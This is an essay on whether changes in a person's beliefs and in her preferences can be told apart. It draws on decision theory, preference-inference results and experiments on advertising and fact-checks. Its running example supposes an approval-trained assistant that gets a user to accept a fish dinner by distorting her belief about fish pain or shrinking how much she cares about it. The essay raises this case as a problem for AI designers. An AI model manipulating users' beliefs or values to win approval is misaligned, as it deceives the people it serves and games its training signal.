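# Whether changes in human beliefs and changes in human preferences can be cleanly separated

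## Two ways to change what a person approves of

In decision theory, the study of how agents choose, a belief represents how things are, and a preference ranks outcomes or options. Theorists usually model a belief as the probability a person assigns to a proposition. They model preferences with a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the person prefers. Explaining a choice requires both a belief and a preference. Somebody carries an umbrella because she expects rain and dislikes getting wet, and she will leave it at home if either changes.

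Philosophers and economists have long argued over whether changes in belief and changes in preference are really separate. The question now matters in practice because developers train many AI systems on human approval. People rate what a system produces, and training strengthens whatever earned high ratings. The straightforward way for a system to earn approval is to give people what they already want, but it could also change what they believe or what they want. It seems that a designer could forbid the last two separately, with one rule about honesty and another about leaving people's values alone. Separate rules make sense only if the two kinds of change are distinct and someone can tell them apart.

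### A fish dinner in numbers

Most discussions start from a model that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954. Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change*, an introduction to the philosophical literature, lay out its ingredients: acts, which are what the person can choose; states of the world, which are what she is unsure about; and consequences, which are what an act brings about in a given state. Probabilities belong to the states and utilities to the consequences. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its consequences, weighted by probability:

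EU(act) = Σ P(state) × U(consequence of the act in that state)

The person prefers whichever act has the highest expected utility.

Suppose someone is deciding whether to accept a fish dinner. She values the dinner at 5 if fish feel no pain and at 5 − 20 = −15 if they do, and she values going without it at 0. She gives a probability of 0.4 to fish feeling pain. The dinner's expected utility is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × (−15) = −3, so she declines.

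Now suppose an AI assistant plans her meals, and its training rewards it whenever she approves of what it serves. It can serve something else, such as a lentil stew. It can also lower her probability of fish pain to 0.2, or leave that probability unchanged and lower the weight she puts on fish pain from 20 to 10. With either change, the dinner comes to 5 − 4 = +1.

| | Probability that fish feel pain | Worth of the dinner if they do not | Worth of the dinner if they do | Expected utility |
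|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.4 | 5 | −15 | −3 |
| After a change of belief | 0.2 | 5 | −15 | +1 |
| After a change of preference | 0.4 | 5 | −5 | +1 |

She accepts the dinner in both of the lower rows, although nothing about the fish has changed in either. Her approval depends only on whether the probability multiplied by the weight is less than 5. Lowering only the probability, to 0.3, leaves the dinner at −1, and lowering only the weight, to 16, leaves it at −1.4, but doing both raises it to +0.2. A rule that allowed small nudges of each kind would therefore allow her choice to be reversed.

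### Basic and derived preferences

Her refusal of the dinner is a derived preference: a preference for an option that follows from basic preferences together with beliefs about what the option brings. Her aversion to fish being in pain is a basic preference, one she has for its own sake and that ordinary factual news should leave unchanged. (Much of the literature says "fundamental" or "intrinsic" for "basic".)

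Derived preferences routinely change with new information. Strohmaier and Messerli give the example of a choice between two lottery tickets. The chooser has seen that the left-hand ticket is number 12345 and gives it a 0.001 per cent chance of winning, so she hardly cares which ticket she gets. Then she learns that 12345 is the winning number. Her new probability for any proposition is her old probability for it conditional on this news, A, written Q(·) = P(·|A). Her probability that the left-hand ticket wins is now 99.999 per cent, which allows for the chance that she misread something. She now strongly prefers that ticket, but her values have not changed, since she wanted a winning ticket all along.

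On Strohmaier and Messerli's account, a preference is basic if no other preference, together with beliefs, grounds or justifies it. Someone who is repeatedly asked why she prefers one thing to another will at some point answer that she just does. The same preference can be basic for one person and not for another. Two believers may both want to do good and to obey God, but one wants to obey because she wants to do good and thinks that God commands the good, while the other wants to do good because she wants to obey God.

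Even true information can change what a person wants for its own sake, so the arrival of information does not settle which kind of change has taken place. Strohmaier and Messerli describe an outgoing person who loses her taste for company after a letter tells her that someone she loved has died. The news causes a change in her basic preferences rather than showing her that parties lack something she wanted from them.

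Standard theory rules out such a case. *Where do preferences come from?* (Dietrich and List 2012) summarises the theory as holding that an agent never changes her preferences over fully specified outcomes, and at most changes her preferences over actions after learning more about their likely outcomes. Since her basic preferences are fixed, only a change in belief can explain a change in her ranking.

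The economists Stigler and Becker (1977) took this furthest in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*. They proposed to treat tastes as fixed and the same for everyone, like the Rocky Mountains, and to look for differences in prices and incomes behind every apparent change of taste. In their account, people ultimately want "commodities" such as music appreciation or social prestige, which they produce for themselves from market goods, time and skill. Someone who listens to more and more music has become better at appreciating it, so each unit of appreciation takes less of her time and money. They explain advertising the same way, though it looks like the clearest case of manufactured desire. If an advertisement persuades a buyer that a piece of jewellery brings more prestige than she had thought, the price of a unit of prestige has fallen in her eyes. She buys the jewellery because she believes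 ("correctly or incorrectly", as Stigler and Becker put it) that she is getting more for her money. On this view the bottom row of the table never occurs, and whatever the assistant did to make the dinner acceptable worked by changing the person's beliefs.

Bradley (2009), in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, examines this claim against three models. The simplest explains every change of preference by a change in the agent's information. But such an explanation is nearly always available to someone who describes the outcomes finely enough. Suppose a person distinguishes mild fish pain, which she gives a weight of 10, from intense fish pain, which she gives a weight of 30, and assigns each a probability of 0.2. Her expected loss is 2 + 6 = 8, as before. If she then becomes convinced that any pain would be mild, but still gives pain a probability of 0.4, her expected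 loss is 4 and the dinner comes to +1. Someone using only the coarser description would report that the weight of pain had dropped from 20 to 10.

The redescription can exist without being true. Dietrich and List describe its implications. The person must already have given some probability to every refined outcome, so she can never have been unaware of one. She can never be dynamically inconsistent, which rules out the man who stays out of a bar because he expects the sight of wine to reverse his present preference against drinking. And because learning narrows down the possibilities, it becomes very hard to explain someone whose preferences switch back and forth. Strohmaier and Messerli quote with approval Bradley's related complaint that the beliefs one must invent to keep tastes constant can be as ad hoc as the changes of taste they replace. They also give a causal argument. Heroin acts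 on the nervous system, and preferences are states of the nervous system, so it would be surprising if the drug altered so much there and left every basic preference intact.

Stigler and Becker say that their thesis cannot be proved directly and should be judged by how useful it is to economists. Judged that way, the thesis is sound advice to look for a change of belief before concluding that tastes have changed. But it looks false as a claim about what goes on in people. Dietrich and List (2011), in *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change*, mention a businessman who gives his life to charity after surviving a plane crash, and a racist who drops his racism after becoming close to a neighbour. Both presumably learned something, but it is hard to believe that what they learned explains the whole change.

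Their own proposal is that alternatives differ along many dimensions, of which only some are "motivationally salient" for a person at a given time, meaning that they play a part in shaping her preferences. They show that, under two fairly mild axioms and with at least three dimensions that can make a difference, the utility of an alternative x is a sum over the set S of salient dimensions:

u_S(x) = Σ v_j(x_j), for all j in S

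Here x_j is where the alternative lies on dimension j, and v_j is the value the person puts on that. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out that decision analysts already had a standard model of roughly this shape, multi-attribute utility theory, which represents an alternative by a list of its relevant attributes. Dietrich and List add that S can change. The fish dinner has two such terms, the meal itself and the suffering of the fish. If the suffering stops being salient, the dinner is worth the full 5 to the person, even though she may still give fish pain a probability of 0.4 and would say so if asked.

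This is a formal account of a preference changing with no change of belief, so it fits the bottom row of the table. But Dietrich and List point out that one can equally say the person's basic preferences, over dinners as she perceives them, stayed the same and her perception of this dinner changed. They think we may have to turn to psychology to decide between the two readings.

### Why the two incentives look distinct

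The usual reason for keeping the two apart is that a false belief can be checked against the world and a changed preference cannot. If the assistant tells the person that fish almost certainly feel nothing, she can look at what biologists know about the nerves and behaviour of fish and find that the evidence does not support the claim. If the assistant has brought the weight down from 20 to 10, no experiment would show that 10 is the wrong number. This idea goes back to David Hume, whom Dietrich and List quote on the point. He held that a passion is unreasonable only when a false judgment comes with it, and that even then the judgment is unreasonable, not the passion. Followers of Immanuel Kant disagree, holding that reason can assess a person's ends as well as her means, but even they would not assess her ends by comparing them with the facts about fish.

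The two kinds of influence also call for different rules. Nobody would want to forbid an assistant to change people's beliefs, since that would forbid it to inform them. If good evidence shows that fish probably feel no pain, then lowering the person's probability that they do to 0.2 helps her get what she already wanted. We can judge whether a change in belief is welcome by whether it makes the belief more accurate, but there is no similar standard for basic preferences, so a designer may well prefer that the assistant not change them at all.

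The check against the world is less direct than it sounds, however, because nobody observes a fish's pain. The person infers it from how the animal behaves when hurt and from what she knows of its nerves. That makes it a latent variable in her world model, which is her whole picture of what exists and how it behaves. Her utility function takes this variable as its input, so the −15 in the table applies to fish being in pain, not to her thinking that they are or to anything she could see on the plate.

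Her approval therefore depends on her estimate of whether fish feel pain, but what she cares about is whether they actually do. If the assistant lowers her probability to 0.2 without good grounds and fish do feel pain, she approves of a dinner that is worth −15 by her own unchanged preferences, and she may never find out. The things she has preferences about are also part of the picture of the world that her beliefs make up. Savage's framework obscures this somewhat, because it requires the utility of a consequence to be independent of the state in which it comes about and gives people no preferences over states, although this person surely would rather that fish felt no pain even if she never ate another one. In the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's rival framework, as Strohmaier and Messerli explain, belief and preference both range over propositions, and a single desirability function replaces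 utility and expected utility. Theorists can add a distinction between more and less basic preferences, but the framework doesn't include one. The fact that Savage's framework represents beliefs and preferences separately is therefore not much evidence that they are separate in people.

### Three tests of a clean separation

It helps to fix in advance what would count as a clean separation. Three tests seem reasonable.

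The first is independence. It must be possible to change the belief while the preference stays fixed, and to change the preference while the belief stays fixed. This is trivial on paper, where any probability can be paired with any weight. The economist Ken Binmore made it a principle that preferences, beliefs and assessments of what is feasible should all be independent of one another, though Strohmaier and Messerli note that it is not entirely clear whether he meant probabilistic, causal or some other independence. Causal independence is what matters for an assistant that acts on a real person, because the question is whether it could tell or show her something that would change the 0.4 without changing the 20. Bradley doubts that any preference is immune to learning. People want wealth, but not if it will make others envious enough to kill them, and even a preference for chocolate over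 strawberry ice cream depends on beliefs. Some of this is only the ordinary dependence of derived preferences on information. The bereaved person's letter is a harder case, because there a new belief affected a basic preference.

The second is detection, which means an observer must be able to tell which of the two changed. Her approval of the dinner can't show this, because it is +1 either way. The observer needs other evidence that differs between the two lower rows of the table.

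The third test is that we can still use the earlier preference to judge outcomes after the belief has changed. The example in the table passes. When the probability has fallen to 0.2, her original utility function still puts the dinner at 5 if fish feel no pain and at −15 if they do, so whether the assistant served her well by her original standard depends only on whether fish feel pain. We can therefore say that a false belief harms her by that standard. But this requires that her new picture of the world still contain the thing her preference was about. Suppose she comes to think that "pain", as she understood it, is not something a fish could either have or lack. Then neither the 5 nor the −15 corresponds to a possible state, and her old utility function assigns no number to the meal.

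## Why choices alone do not show which of the two changed

The assistant could win approval for the fish dinner by halving either the probability the person gives to fish feeling pain or the weight she puts on their pain. To find out which one it halved, an observer has to see her make another choice, and a bet seems ideal. Suppose biologists are about to settle whether fish feel pain, and someone offers her a ticket that pays $10 if they conclude that fish do. If she originally gives this a probability of 0.4, she should pay up to $4 for the ticket. She should pay only up to $2 if the assistant halved her probability, but still up to $4 if it halved the weight. The method goes back to work by Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, published in 1931 and 1937.

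### What a dollar is worth if fish feel pain

The bet reveals her probability only if money is worth as much to her in one state as in the other, and it may not be. If fish feel pain, she may want to give her spare money to a campaign against cruel fishing. Let p be her probability that fish feel pain, and let m be the worth of a dollar to her if they do, relative to its worth if they do not. The highest price x she will pay for the ticket balances what she expects to gain against what she expects to lose:

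p × m × (10 − x) = (1 − p) × x

The price is $4 when p = 0.4 and m = 1, but also when p = 0.2 and m = 8/3. The assistant's influence can also change m. If it makes her care less about fish, the campaign loses its appeal and a dollar is worth less to her in that state. Suppose her probability stays at 0.4 while m falls from 1.5 to 1. Her price then falls from $5 to $4, and an observer who assumes that m is always 1 will conclude that her probability fell from 0.5 to 0.4.

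This is the problem of state-dependent utility. Savage avoids it by requiring that utility not depend on the state, but that is an assumption about the person that her bets cannot confirm. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, describes a woman whose paralysed husband has, she believes, a 10 per cent chance of recovering within a year. An insurer offers to pay her $100,000 if he does not recover. She will pay at most $10,000 for the policy, because money would mean far more to her if he were well enough to enjoy it with her. Anyone who assumed that money was worth the same to her either way would conclude that she put his chance of recovery at 90 per cent. Her actual belief of 10 per cent fits the same choice if a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her when he recovers as when he does not.

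The difficulty is not confined to odd cases. Take any probabilities P that fit a person's choices, and any other probabilities P′ that give every state some chance. The new probabilities fit equally well if we rescale the utilities in each state s:

u′(in state s) = u(in state s) × P(s) / P′(s)

If we lower the probability of fish pain from 0.4 to 0.2, the formula changes the dinner's utilities from −15 and 5 to −30 and 3.75, and the expected utility is 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 3.75 = −3, as before. The expected utility of every other option also stays the same, so we could not tell even from a complete record of her choices between acts whether her probability was 0.4 or 0.2.

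Paying people for accurate forecasts does not help either. Experimenters often use a scoring rule, which pays more the closer a person's stated probability comes to the truth. Tsakas shows that under one standard rule the wife would do best to report a 90 per cent chance of recovery, because she would rather have the money if he recovers. No rule of this kind could elicit honest reports from everyone, because two people with different beliefs can have identical preferences over payments. They will then give identical reports, at least one of which will be false.

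Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, asks when an observer would notice that a person's bets misrepresent his beliefs. In his example, Mr Smith's wife is about to have an operation that will either cure her or kill her, and Mr Smith can bet on the outcome. If her death would make him more cautious with money, the outcome he prefers to bet on can depend on the size of the stakes, which violates one of Savage's axioms and so alerts the observer. If her death would turn him into an ascetic who prefers less money to more, his choices violate another axiom. But if he would only be downhearted and enjoy each dollar half as much, his choices satisfy all of Savage's axioms, and he bets as if success had a probability of 2/3 even though he thinks success and failure equally likely. His choices also satisfy the axioms if he would be so devastated that money meant nothing to him, and Savage's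 method then assigns his wife's death a probability of zero.

Savage told the economist Robert Aumann in a letter that the problem was serious, but that he would live with it until something better came along. He suggested redescribing the consequences, so that "$50 and the operation has failed" and "$50 and the operation has succeeded" count as different consequences. Baccelli objects that the framework then requires Mr Smith to rank impossible options, such as one that gives him "$50 and the operation has succeeded" even if the operation fails. The redescription also rules out state-dependent utility by definition, when the point was to find out whether Mr Smith has it.

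### What her choices do reveal

Her choices still rule out many explanations. Suppose she can sign a contract now that pays her to eat the fish only if biologists establish that fish feel pain. If a dollar is worth one unit of utility to her in that case, she will ask for $15. The probability she assigns to that finding doesn't affect her price, because she would eat the fish and receive the money only if the finding is made. After the change of belief she will still ask for $15, but after the change of preference she will ask for $5. An observer who had offered her the contract both before and after the change could therefore tell the two lower rows of the table apart.

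A change of belief can be mistaken only for a change of preference that rescales everything she has at stake in a state, including the money as well as the dinner. Lowering her probability that fish feel pain from 0.4 to 0.2 has the same effect on her choices as leaving it at 0.4 and making her care 3/8 as much, relative to the other state, about everything that happens if they do. Mr Smith's downheartedness is a change of this sort. The contract does not quite settle what changed even for the dinner, because a price that falls from $15 to $5 could also mean that she now expects the pain to be milder, as in the earlier case of mild and intense pain.

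### Three ways of closing the gap

Economists have looked for further choices that would fix the probability. Jacques Drèze studied people who can influence which state comes about, like an archer who can miss on purpose. We can learn how much such a person values each state from what she tries to bring about, given what she stands to win. Drèze proved that choices identify her probabilities completely if she has enough influence, and partially if she has less. He also found that choices do not identify her probabilities if she has no influence. Nobody can influence whether fish feel pain, so his method does not help here.

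Karni and Schmeidler (1980), in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, tried to determine both probability and utility without assuming that a person's preferences in different states are related. In the version in their later note of the same title, the person has a second set of preferences, over lotteries whose prizes are combinations of a state and a payoff. Each lottery states the chances of its prizes, so her own beliefs do not affect how she ranks them. If she is told to suppose that fish feel pain with a probability of one half, she might be indifferent between an extra $3 if they do and an extra $8 if they do not. Then m is 8/3, and if she pays $4 for the ticket, her probability that fish feel pain must be 0.2.

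The full theory also requires her to compare lotteries that give the states different chances. Baccelli points out that no real choice corresponds to such a comparison, because people choose based on the beliefs they have and never choose between sets of beliefs. He concludes that any complete solution must use preferences that do not correspond to real choices.

Tsakas tries to use only ordinary bets on something else, which he calls a proxy. Suppose someone gives her a report concluding that fish feel pain, and tells her it is equally likely to come from a good laboratory or from a machine that prints conclusions at random. She then makes two bets on where the report came from. One takes effect only if fish do feel pain, and the other only if they do not. Within each of these states, a dollar is worth the same to her wherever the report came from, so m drops out.

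If the report came from the machine, her probability that fish feel pain should stay at p. If it came from the laboratory, her probability should change to q. By Bayes's rule, her probability that the machine produced the report is p/(p + q) if fish feel pain and (1 − p)/(2 − p − q) if they do not. If her bets imply that these two probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8, p must be 0.2 and q must be 0.8.

The method is ingenious, but it works only if she believes what she was told about the even chance, revises her beliefs by Bayes's rule, and does not care where the report came from once the facts about fish are settled. Tsakas accepts that nobody can test this indifference from choices. He argues that the experimenter already knows which states the beliefs are about, and so can look for a proxy that plausibly would not matter to her once she knew the state. That seems right, and it makes the assumption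 much safer than Savage's, but it is still an assumption about what she values.

### Moving value into probability

In Richard Jeffrey's framework, where belief and desirability both apply to propositions, the two trade off even more freely. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, explains the result, which the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved. Let P(X) be the probability of a proposition X and V(X) its desirability. The desirability of X is the average desirability of the different ways in which X could be true, weighted by how probable each of them is given X. By convention, a proposition that is certain to be true has a desirability of 0. Now define a new pair:

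P′(X) = P(X) × (cV(X) + 1)

V′(X) = aV(X) / (cV(X) + 1)

Here a is any positive number, and c is any number that keeps P′ positive for every proposition. The new pair yields the same preferences as the old one.

When cV(X) + 1 is positive, V′ rises whenever V rises, so the propositions stay in the same order. P′ is still a probability. P and P × V both add up over propositions that exclude each other, so P′ does too, and P × V is 0 for the certain proposition, so that proposition keeps a probability of 1. The averaging rule also still holds, because P′ × V′ = a × (P × V).

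Let A be the proposition that fish feel no pain. Suppose a person gives it a probability of 0.5, and values its truth at 1 and its falsehood at −1. With c = 0.5 and a = 1, the transformation gives:

| | P | V | P′ | V′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: fish feel no pain | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 2/3 |
| Not-A: fish feel pain | 0.5 | −1 | 0.25 | −2 |

The left-hand pair describes someone who has no idea whether fish feel pain. The right-hand pair describes someone who is fairly confident that they don't. She would be three times as displeased if they did as she would be pleased if they didn't. The two people rank all propositions in the same order.

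Some of the alternative descriptions are strange. The blog post *Probability is real and value is complex*, which develops an idea of the researcher Scott Garrabrant's, describes a traveller choosing between a left and a right path. In one world, the left path leads to a golden city, worth 1, and the right to bandits, worth −1. In the other, the left path leads to a swamp, worth −0.5, and the right to a pleasant village, worth 0.5. The traveller gives each of the four combinations of world and path a probability of 1/4, so he thinks the worlds are equally likely whichever path he takes. With c = −0.5, the new probability of the golden-city world is 2/7 if he goes left and 2/3 if he goes right. He still prefers to go left, but he now appears to believe that his choice is evidence about which world he is in.

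Bolker's result is looser because Jeffrey's theory requires people to have fewer preferences than Savage's does. Broome reports that Bolker and Jeffrey both give this explanation. In Savage's theory, a person must have preferences over gambles that attach any outcome to any state, such as fine weather tomorrow if a coin lands heads, even though no coin could bring that about. In Jeffrey's theory, a proposition always keeps the probability the person actually gives it. Jeffrey thought the main advantage of his theory was that people need not imagine such gambles.

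There are two known ways to make the probabilities unique again. One is to assume that desirability has no upper or lower limit. With c = 0.5, any proposition with a desirability below −2 would get a negative probability, and without limits on desirability, every value of c except 0 would give some proposition a negative probability. But Broome notes that nobody has given an intuitively clear account of which features of a person's preferences would make them unlimited in this sense, so it's hard to tell whether anyone's are.

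The other way, which *Subjective naturalism in decision theory* also mentions, is to add the person's judgements about which propositions are more probable. Steele and Stefánsson (2020) report in *Notes to Decision Theory* that two probability functions that rank all the propositions in such a framework in the same order are identical. In the table, a single judgement is enough. If she considers A and not-A equally likely, then 0.5 × (1 + c) must equal 0.5 × (1 − c), so c is 0. But such a judgement is a belief that no choice expresses.

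### People who choose badly

The discussion so far has assumed that people choose rationally given their own beliefs and preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, which is about AI systems that try to infer what people want from their behaviour. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a "planner", which turns that reward function into behaviour and includes all her biases and mistakes. They treat false beliefs as a form of irrationality, so an assistant that misleads her changes her planner, whereas one that alters her values changes her reward function.

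Armstrong and Mindermann allow the observer to know the woman's policy, meaning what she would do in every possible situation. Even then, any reward function is compatible with any policy. The proof pairs the reward function with a planner that ignores it and always produces the observed policy. A woman who refuses fish may want fish to be free of pain and act sensibly on that wish, or she may want them to suffer and always do what serves her aims worst. Adapting a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann add that whatever a system does for her, it may fall far short of what she wants, because some reward function consistent with her behaviour makes the shortfall at least half as bad as the worst possible one.

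Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out absurd ones. An explanation counts as simpler here if a shorter computer program can produce it. Running an explanation's planner on its reward function yields the policy, so no explanation can be much simpler than the policy. But some absurd explanations add almost nothing to the policy. In one, the woman wants nothing and the planner just lists what she does. In another, she wants at each moment to do exactly what she does. Reversing both the planner and the reward function of the sensible explanation also adds very little, so an explanation in which she wants the opposite and chooses what she wants least is about as simple as the sensible one.

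These results hold only for a "reasonable" programming language, one in which a few basic operations have short descriptions. This seems a mild condition, and it is needed because one could always design a language that made the sensible explanation short. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is substantially more complex than the absurd ones. They support this with evidence of how much detail an account of human bias needs. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and seemed to affect it more for chocolate than for wine. But the sensible and the perverse explanation are about equally simple whether or not the conjecture is true, so we can't work out what she wants by choosing the simplest explanation.

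Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake, and that observation alone cannot supply them. They note that people often agree when they judge each other's wants and errors, which suggests that people already share such assumptions.

### Evidence other than choices

Some early theorists said that if two combinations of probability and utility predict the same choices, it makes no difference which we use. That is reasonable for someone who only wants to predict choices. But Tsakas imagines an employer who will extend the paralysed man's contract only if his chance of recovery is above 80 per cent, and who relies on the wife's opinion of that chance. Inferring 90 per cent from her insurance decision would badly mislead the employer. Someone who wants to know whether an assistant deceived a person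 or altered her values is in a similar position, because the answer affects the remedy.

A stronger version of the view is that a person's beliefs and preferences are just whatever numbers represent her choices. If so, there would often be no fact about which of the two had changed. Most philosophers and decision theorists reject this view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Decision Theory*. They take preferences to be judgements that explain choices, although a few defend a more behavioural reading for use in economics. Meacham and Weisberg (2011) argue that theorems like Savage's and Bolker's cannot establish what degrees of belief and utilities are. Joyce (1999) calls it wrong-headed to reduce the laws of rational belief to laws of preference.

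If beliefs and preferences are real states that produce choices, we can look for evidence of them outside those choices. A person can say how likely she thinks it is that fish feel pain. She also uses that belief in reasoning where nothing is at stake for her, such as when she predicts what biologists will find or judges how surprising a new experiment is. The philosophical survey *Measurement of subjective probability* describes a family of approaches that measure beliefs through their relations to one another, without referring to desires.

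An observer can also intervene by telling her the truth about the nerves of fish. If the assistant lowered her probability that fish feel pain with a false claim about those nerves, the correction should bring back her refusal. If it lowered the weight she puts on fish pain by some other means, the correction should make little difference. In the first case, the quantity that changed falls with evidence against fish pain and recovers when the evidence is withdrawn, as a belief should. One could still insist that her beliefs never changed and that the false claim and its correction merely rescaled everything she had at stake, but it is hard to see what calling that quantity a preference would add.

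Armstrong and Mindermann reply that what a person says is also behaviour, so it is already part of her policy. It tells us about her beliefs only if we assume that she mostly means what she says. They are right that the observer always needs some assumptions, but that people usually mean what they say is a far weaker assumption than that everyone is rational, or that a dollar is worth the same to everyone in every state. Their theorem also treats a person as a rule linking situations to actions and leaves out whatever inside her produces the actions. A planner that merely lists her responses and one that reasons about fish could produce the same policy, but they would have different parts, and evidence about how her brain works could in principle distinguish them.

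The theorems therefore show that an observer who sees only a person's choices cannot always tell whether her beliefs or her preferences changed. A developer who records only whether people approve has even less evidence. The theorems do not settle whether her mind contains two separate states to detect. If her bets, reports and reasoning all point to a probability of about 0.4, it would be natural to say that this is what she believes. But if her bets point to 0.2 and her reports to 0.4, there may be no exact number that was her belief all along.

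## Experiments in which beliefs and preferences come apart

Researchers who can compare different people, or ask them questions, have more evidence than an observer who sees only one person's choices. If beliefs and preferences are separate, some influences should change what people believe without changing what they want. Economists have looked for such influences in supermarket purchases, and political scientists have looked for them in surveys and conversations with chatbots.

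### Advertising a new yogurt

DellaVigna and Gentzkow's review of the evidence, *Persuasion* (2010), sorts explanations of how persuasion works into two groups. In belief-based explanations, a message changes what people think is true, while in preference-based ones it affects their behaviour independently of their beliefs. In a simple model with one rational listener, a message that works through her beliefs cannot leave her worse off, but the welfare effect of a message that changes her tastes is harder to determine.

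*Empirically Distinguishing Informative and Prestige Effects of Advertising* (Ackerberg, 2001) separates the two effects without asking anyone what they believed. An advertisement that tells people what a yogurt is like should mainly affect those who have never tried it, since the others already know. An advertisement that gives the yogurt prestige should affect both groups. Any effect on experienced buyers is therefore due to prestige, and any extra effect on new buyers is due to information.

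The yogurt was Yoplait 150, a new brand that nobody had tried when the data began. It spoils quickly, so households could not stock up on it. Adamopoulos (2011), in seminar slides with the same title as the paper, says the data cover about 2,000 households in two local markets from 1986 to 1988, including their purchases, weekly prices and the commercials shown on their televisions. In Ackerberg's model, a household buys the yogurt when its utility exceeds that of the alternatives, and advertising can add to that utility. Adamopoulos reports that advertising adds 2.31 for new buyers (standard error 0.78) and 0.43 for experienced ones (standard error 1.21). The difference, about 1.9, is the part of the effect attributed to information.

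For the average new household, one more commercial a week had the same effect as cutting the price by ten cents. The effect on experienced households was a fifth as large and not statistically different from zero. Ackerberg concluded that the advertisements worked mainly by informing people. He reached the same conclusion in *Advertising, learning, and consumer choice in experience good markets* (2003), using a model of how consumers learn about a product over time.

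The estimate for experienced buyers is very imprecise, however, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −1.9 to 2.8, so a prestige effect as large as the whole effect on new buyers would also fit the data. Ackerberg's inference also depends on the assumption that people who have eaten the yogurt have nothing more to learn about it from advertisements. Eating it teaches them how it tastes, but not whether it has become fashionable. If an advertisement convinced experienced buyers that it had, his test would count their response as prestige. Stigler and Becker would call it a change of belief, as they did with the jewellery, although DellaVigna and Gentzkow list their theory among the preference-based ones. Conversely, if an image attracted people only until they had formed a habit, the test would count its effect as information.

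Advertisements that put people off are easier to interpret. In *Advertising, the matchmaker*, Anand and Shachar (2011) studied advertisements for television shows with a model that separates an advertisement's direct effect on utility from its effect on what viewers know. The model implies that an informative advertisement can make a viewer less likely to watch the show, presumably because she learns that it doesn't suit her tastes. An advertisement that only made the show more attractive could not have this effect.

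Beliefs should also respond to the credibility of the source. DellaVigna and Gentzkow describe a study by Chiang and Knight of newspaper endorsements of Al Gore for president. The *Denver Post*'s surprise endorsement won over an estimated 6.5 per cent of readers who did not already support him, compared with 2 per cent for the *New York Times*'s predictable one. The estimates are rough, but they make sense if readers treat an endorsement as evidence, because an endorsement from a paper that always backs the same party is weak evidence about this year's candidate. If endorsements only made a candidate more likeable, there would be no obvious reason for surprise to matter.

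### Corrected beliefs and unchanged attitudes

Surveys allow a more direct test, because researchers can correct a factual belief and then ask about an attitude that might depend on it. Americans greatly overestimate the share of immigrants in their country's population. In one survey, their average estimate was 28 per cent, when the correct figure was 12. People who give higher estimates also tend to be more hostile to immigration, so one might expect learning the correct figure to make them less hostile.

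*The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration* (Hopkins, Sides and Citrin, 2019) reports seven survey experiments conducted over 11 years. The researchers typically told a randomly chosen group that, according to the Census Bureau, about 12 of every 100 people living in the United States were born abroad. This changed people's beliefs about the size of the immigrant population. In one experiment, according to Sides on the political science site Good Authority, estimates fell by six percentage points among people who saw the figure and by 11 among those whose own guesses the researchers had explicitly corrected. But attitudes to immigration did not change in any consistent way.

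An earlier version of the paper, Hopkins, Sides and Citrin (2016), gives details of four of the surveys. One question asked whether the country should admit more or fewer legal immigrants, on a scale from 1 (a lot more) to 5 (a lot fewer). The table shows how people who received the correct figure differed from people who only guessed.

| Survey | Difference in support for restriction | Standard error |
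|---|---|---|
| 2006 | +0.24 | 0.12 |
| 2008 | −0.29 | 0.14 |
| 2010, Knowledge Networks | +0.23 | 0.11 |
| 2010, YouGov | +0.04 | 0.10 |

Researchers might have concluded from the 2006 survey alone that correct information makes people more hostile, and from the 2008 survey alone the opposite. Hopkins and colleagues call this a cautionary tale about relying on single experiments. When they combined the two surveys from 2010, the difference was 0.10, with a standard error of 0.07. For comparison, four more years of education were associated with a difference of 0.46 in the other direction.

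They also checked some obvious explanations for the weak effect. People who had guessed above 35 per cent, and so had the most to learn, responded much like everyone else. In an experiment with 310 people, those who were told the immigrant share in their own ZIP code gave much the same answers as those who only guessed it. Another group of 470 guessed, on average, that 21 per cent of US residents were in the country illegally, when researchers put the figure at about 3 per cent. Correcting this moved their policy views by only 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 5.

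Nyhan, Porter and colleagues, in *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, found a similar pattern with attitudes to a candidate. In his speech to the 2016 Republican convention, Donald Trump described a country of rising crime. That September, the researchers gave people either an article about birdwatching or a news article about the speech. Some versions of the news article included a fact-check citing FBI figures that showed the homicide rate had halved since 1991. Some of these also quoted Trump's campaign chairman rejecting the figures. The researchers recruited 1,203 people through the polling firm Morning Consult and, in a separate sample, 2,983 through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

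Trump supporters accepted much of the correction. In the Morning Consult sample, they gave their belief about crime on a five-point scale, where higher numbers meant a greater increase. Their average was 4.17 without the fact-check, 3.31 with it, and 3.62 when the chairman's denial followed it. Yet their rating of Trump hardly changed. Supporters who saw the fact-check rated him 0.10 points lower out of five than those who read the article without it in the Morning Consult sample, and 0.21 points lower in the other sample. Neither difference was statistically significant.

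The second experiment took place on the night of the first presidential debate. Trump had said that thousands of jobs were leaving Michigan and Ohio, and half the participants read a fact-check saying that unemployment had fallen in both states. This moved Trump supporters' beliefs about unemployment 0.54 points towards the truth on a five-point scale, and Clinton supporters' 0.34. In a follow-up five days later, Trump supporters who had seen the fact-check were somewhat less likely to say that he had won the debate, but about as likely as before to favour him and to plan to vote for him.

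In the Mechanical Turk sample, Trump's rating fell by 0.21. The fall was not statistically significant, but its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.46 to a rise of 0.04, so a modest loss of favour is quite possible. The fact-check lowered the same people's beliefs about crime by 0.97, so we can be fairly confident that their attitudes changed much less than their beliefs.

### What an unchanged attitude shows

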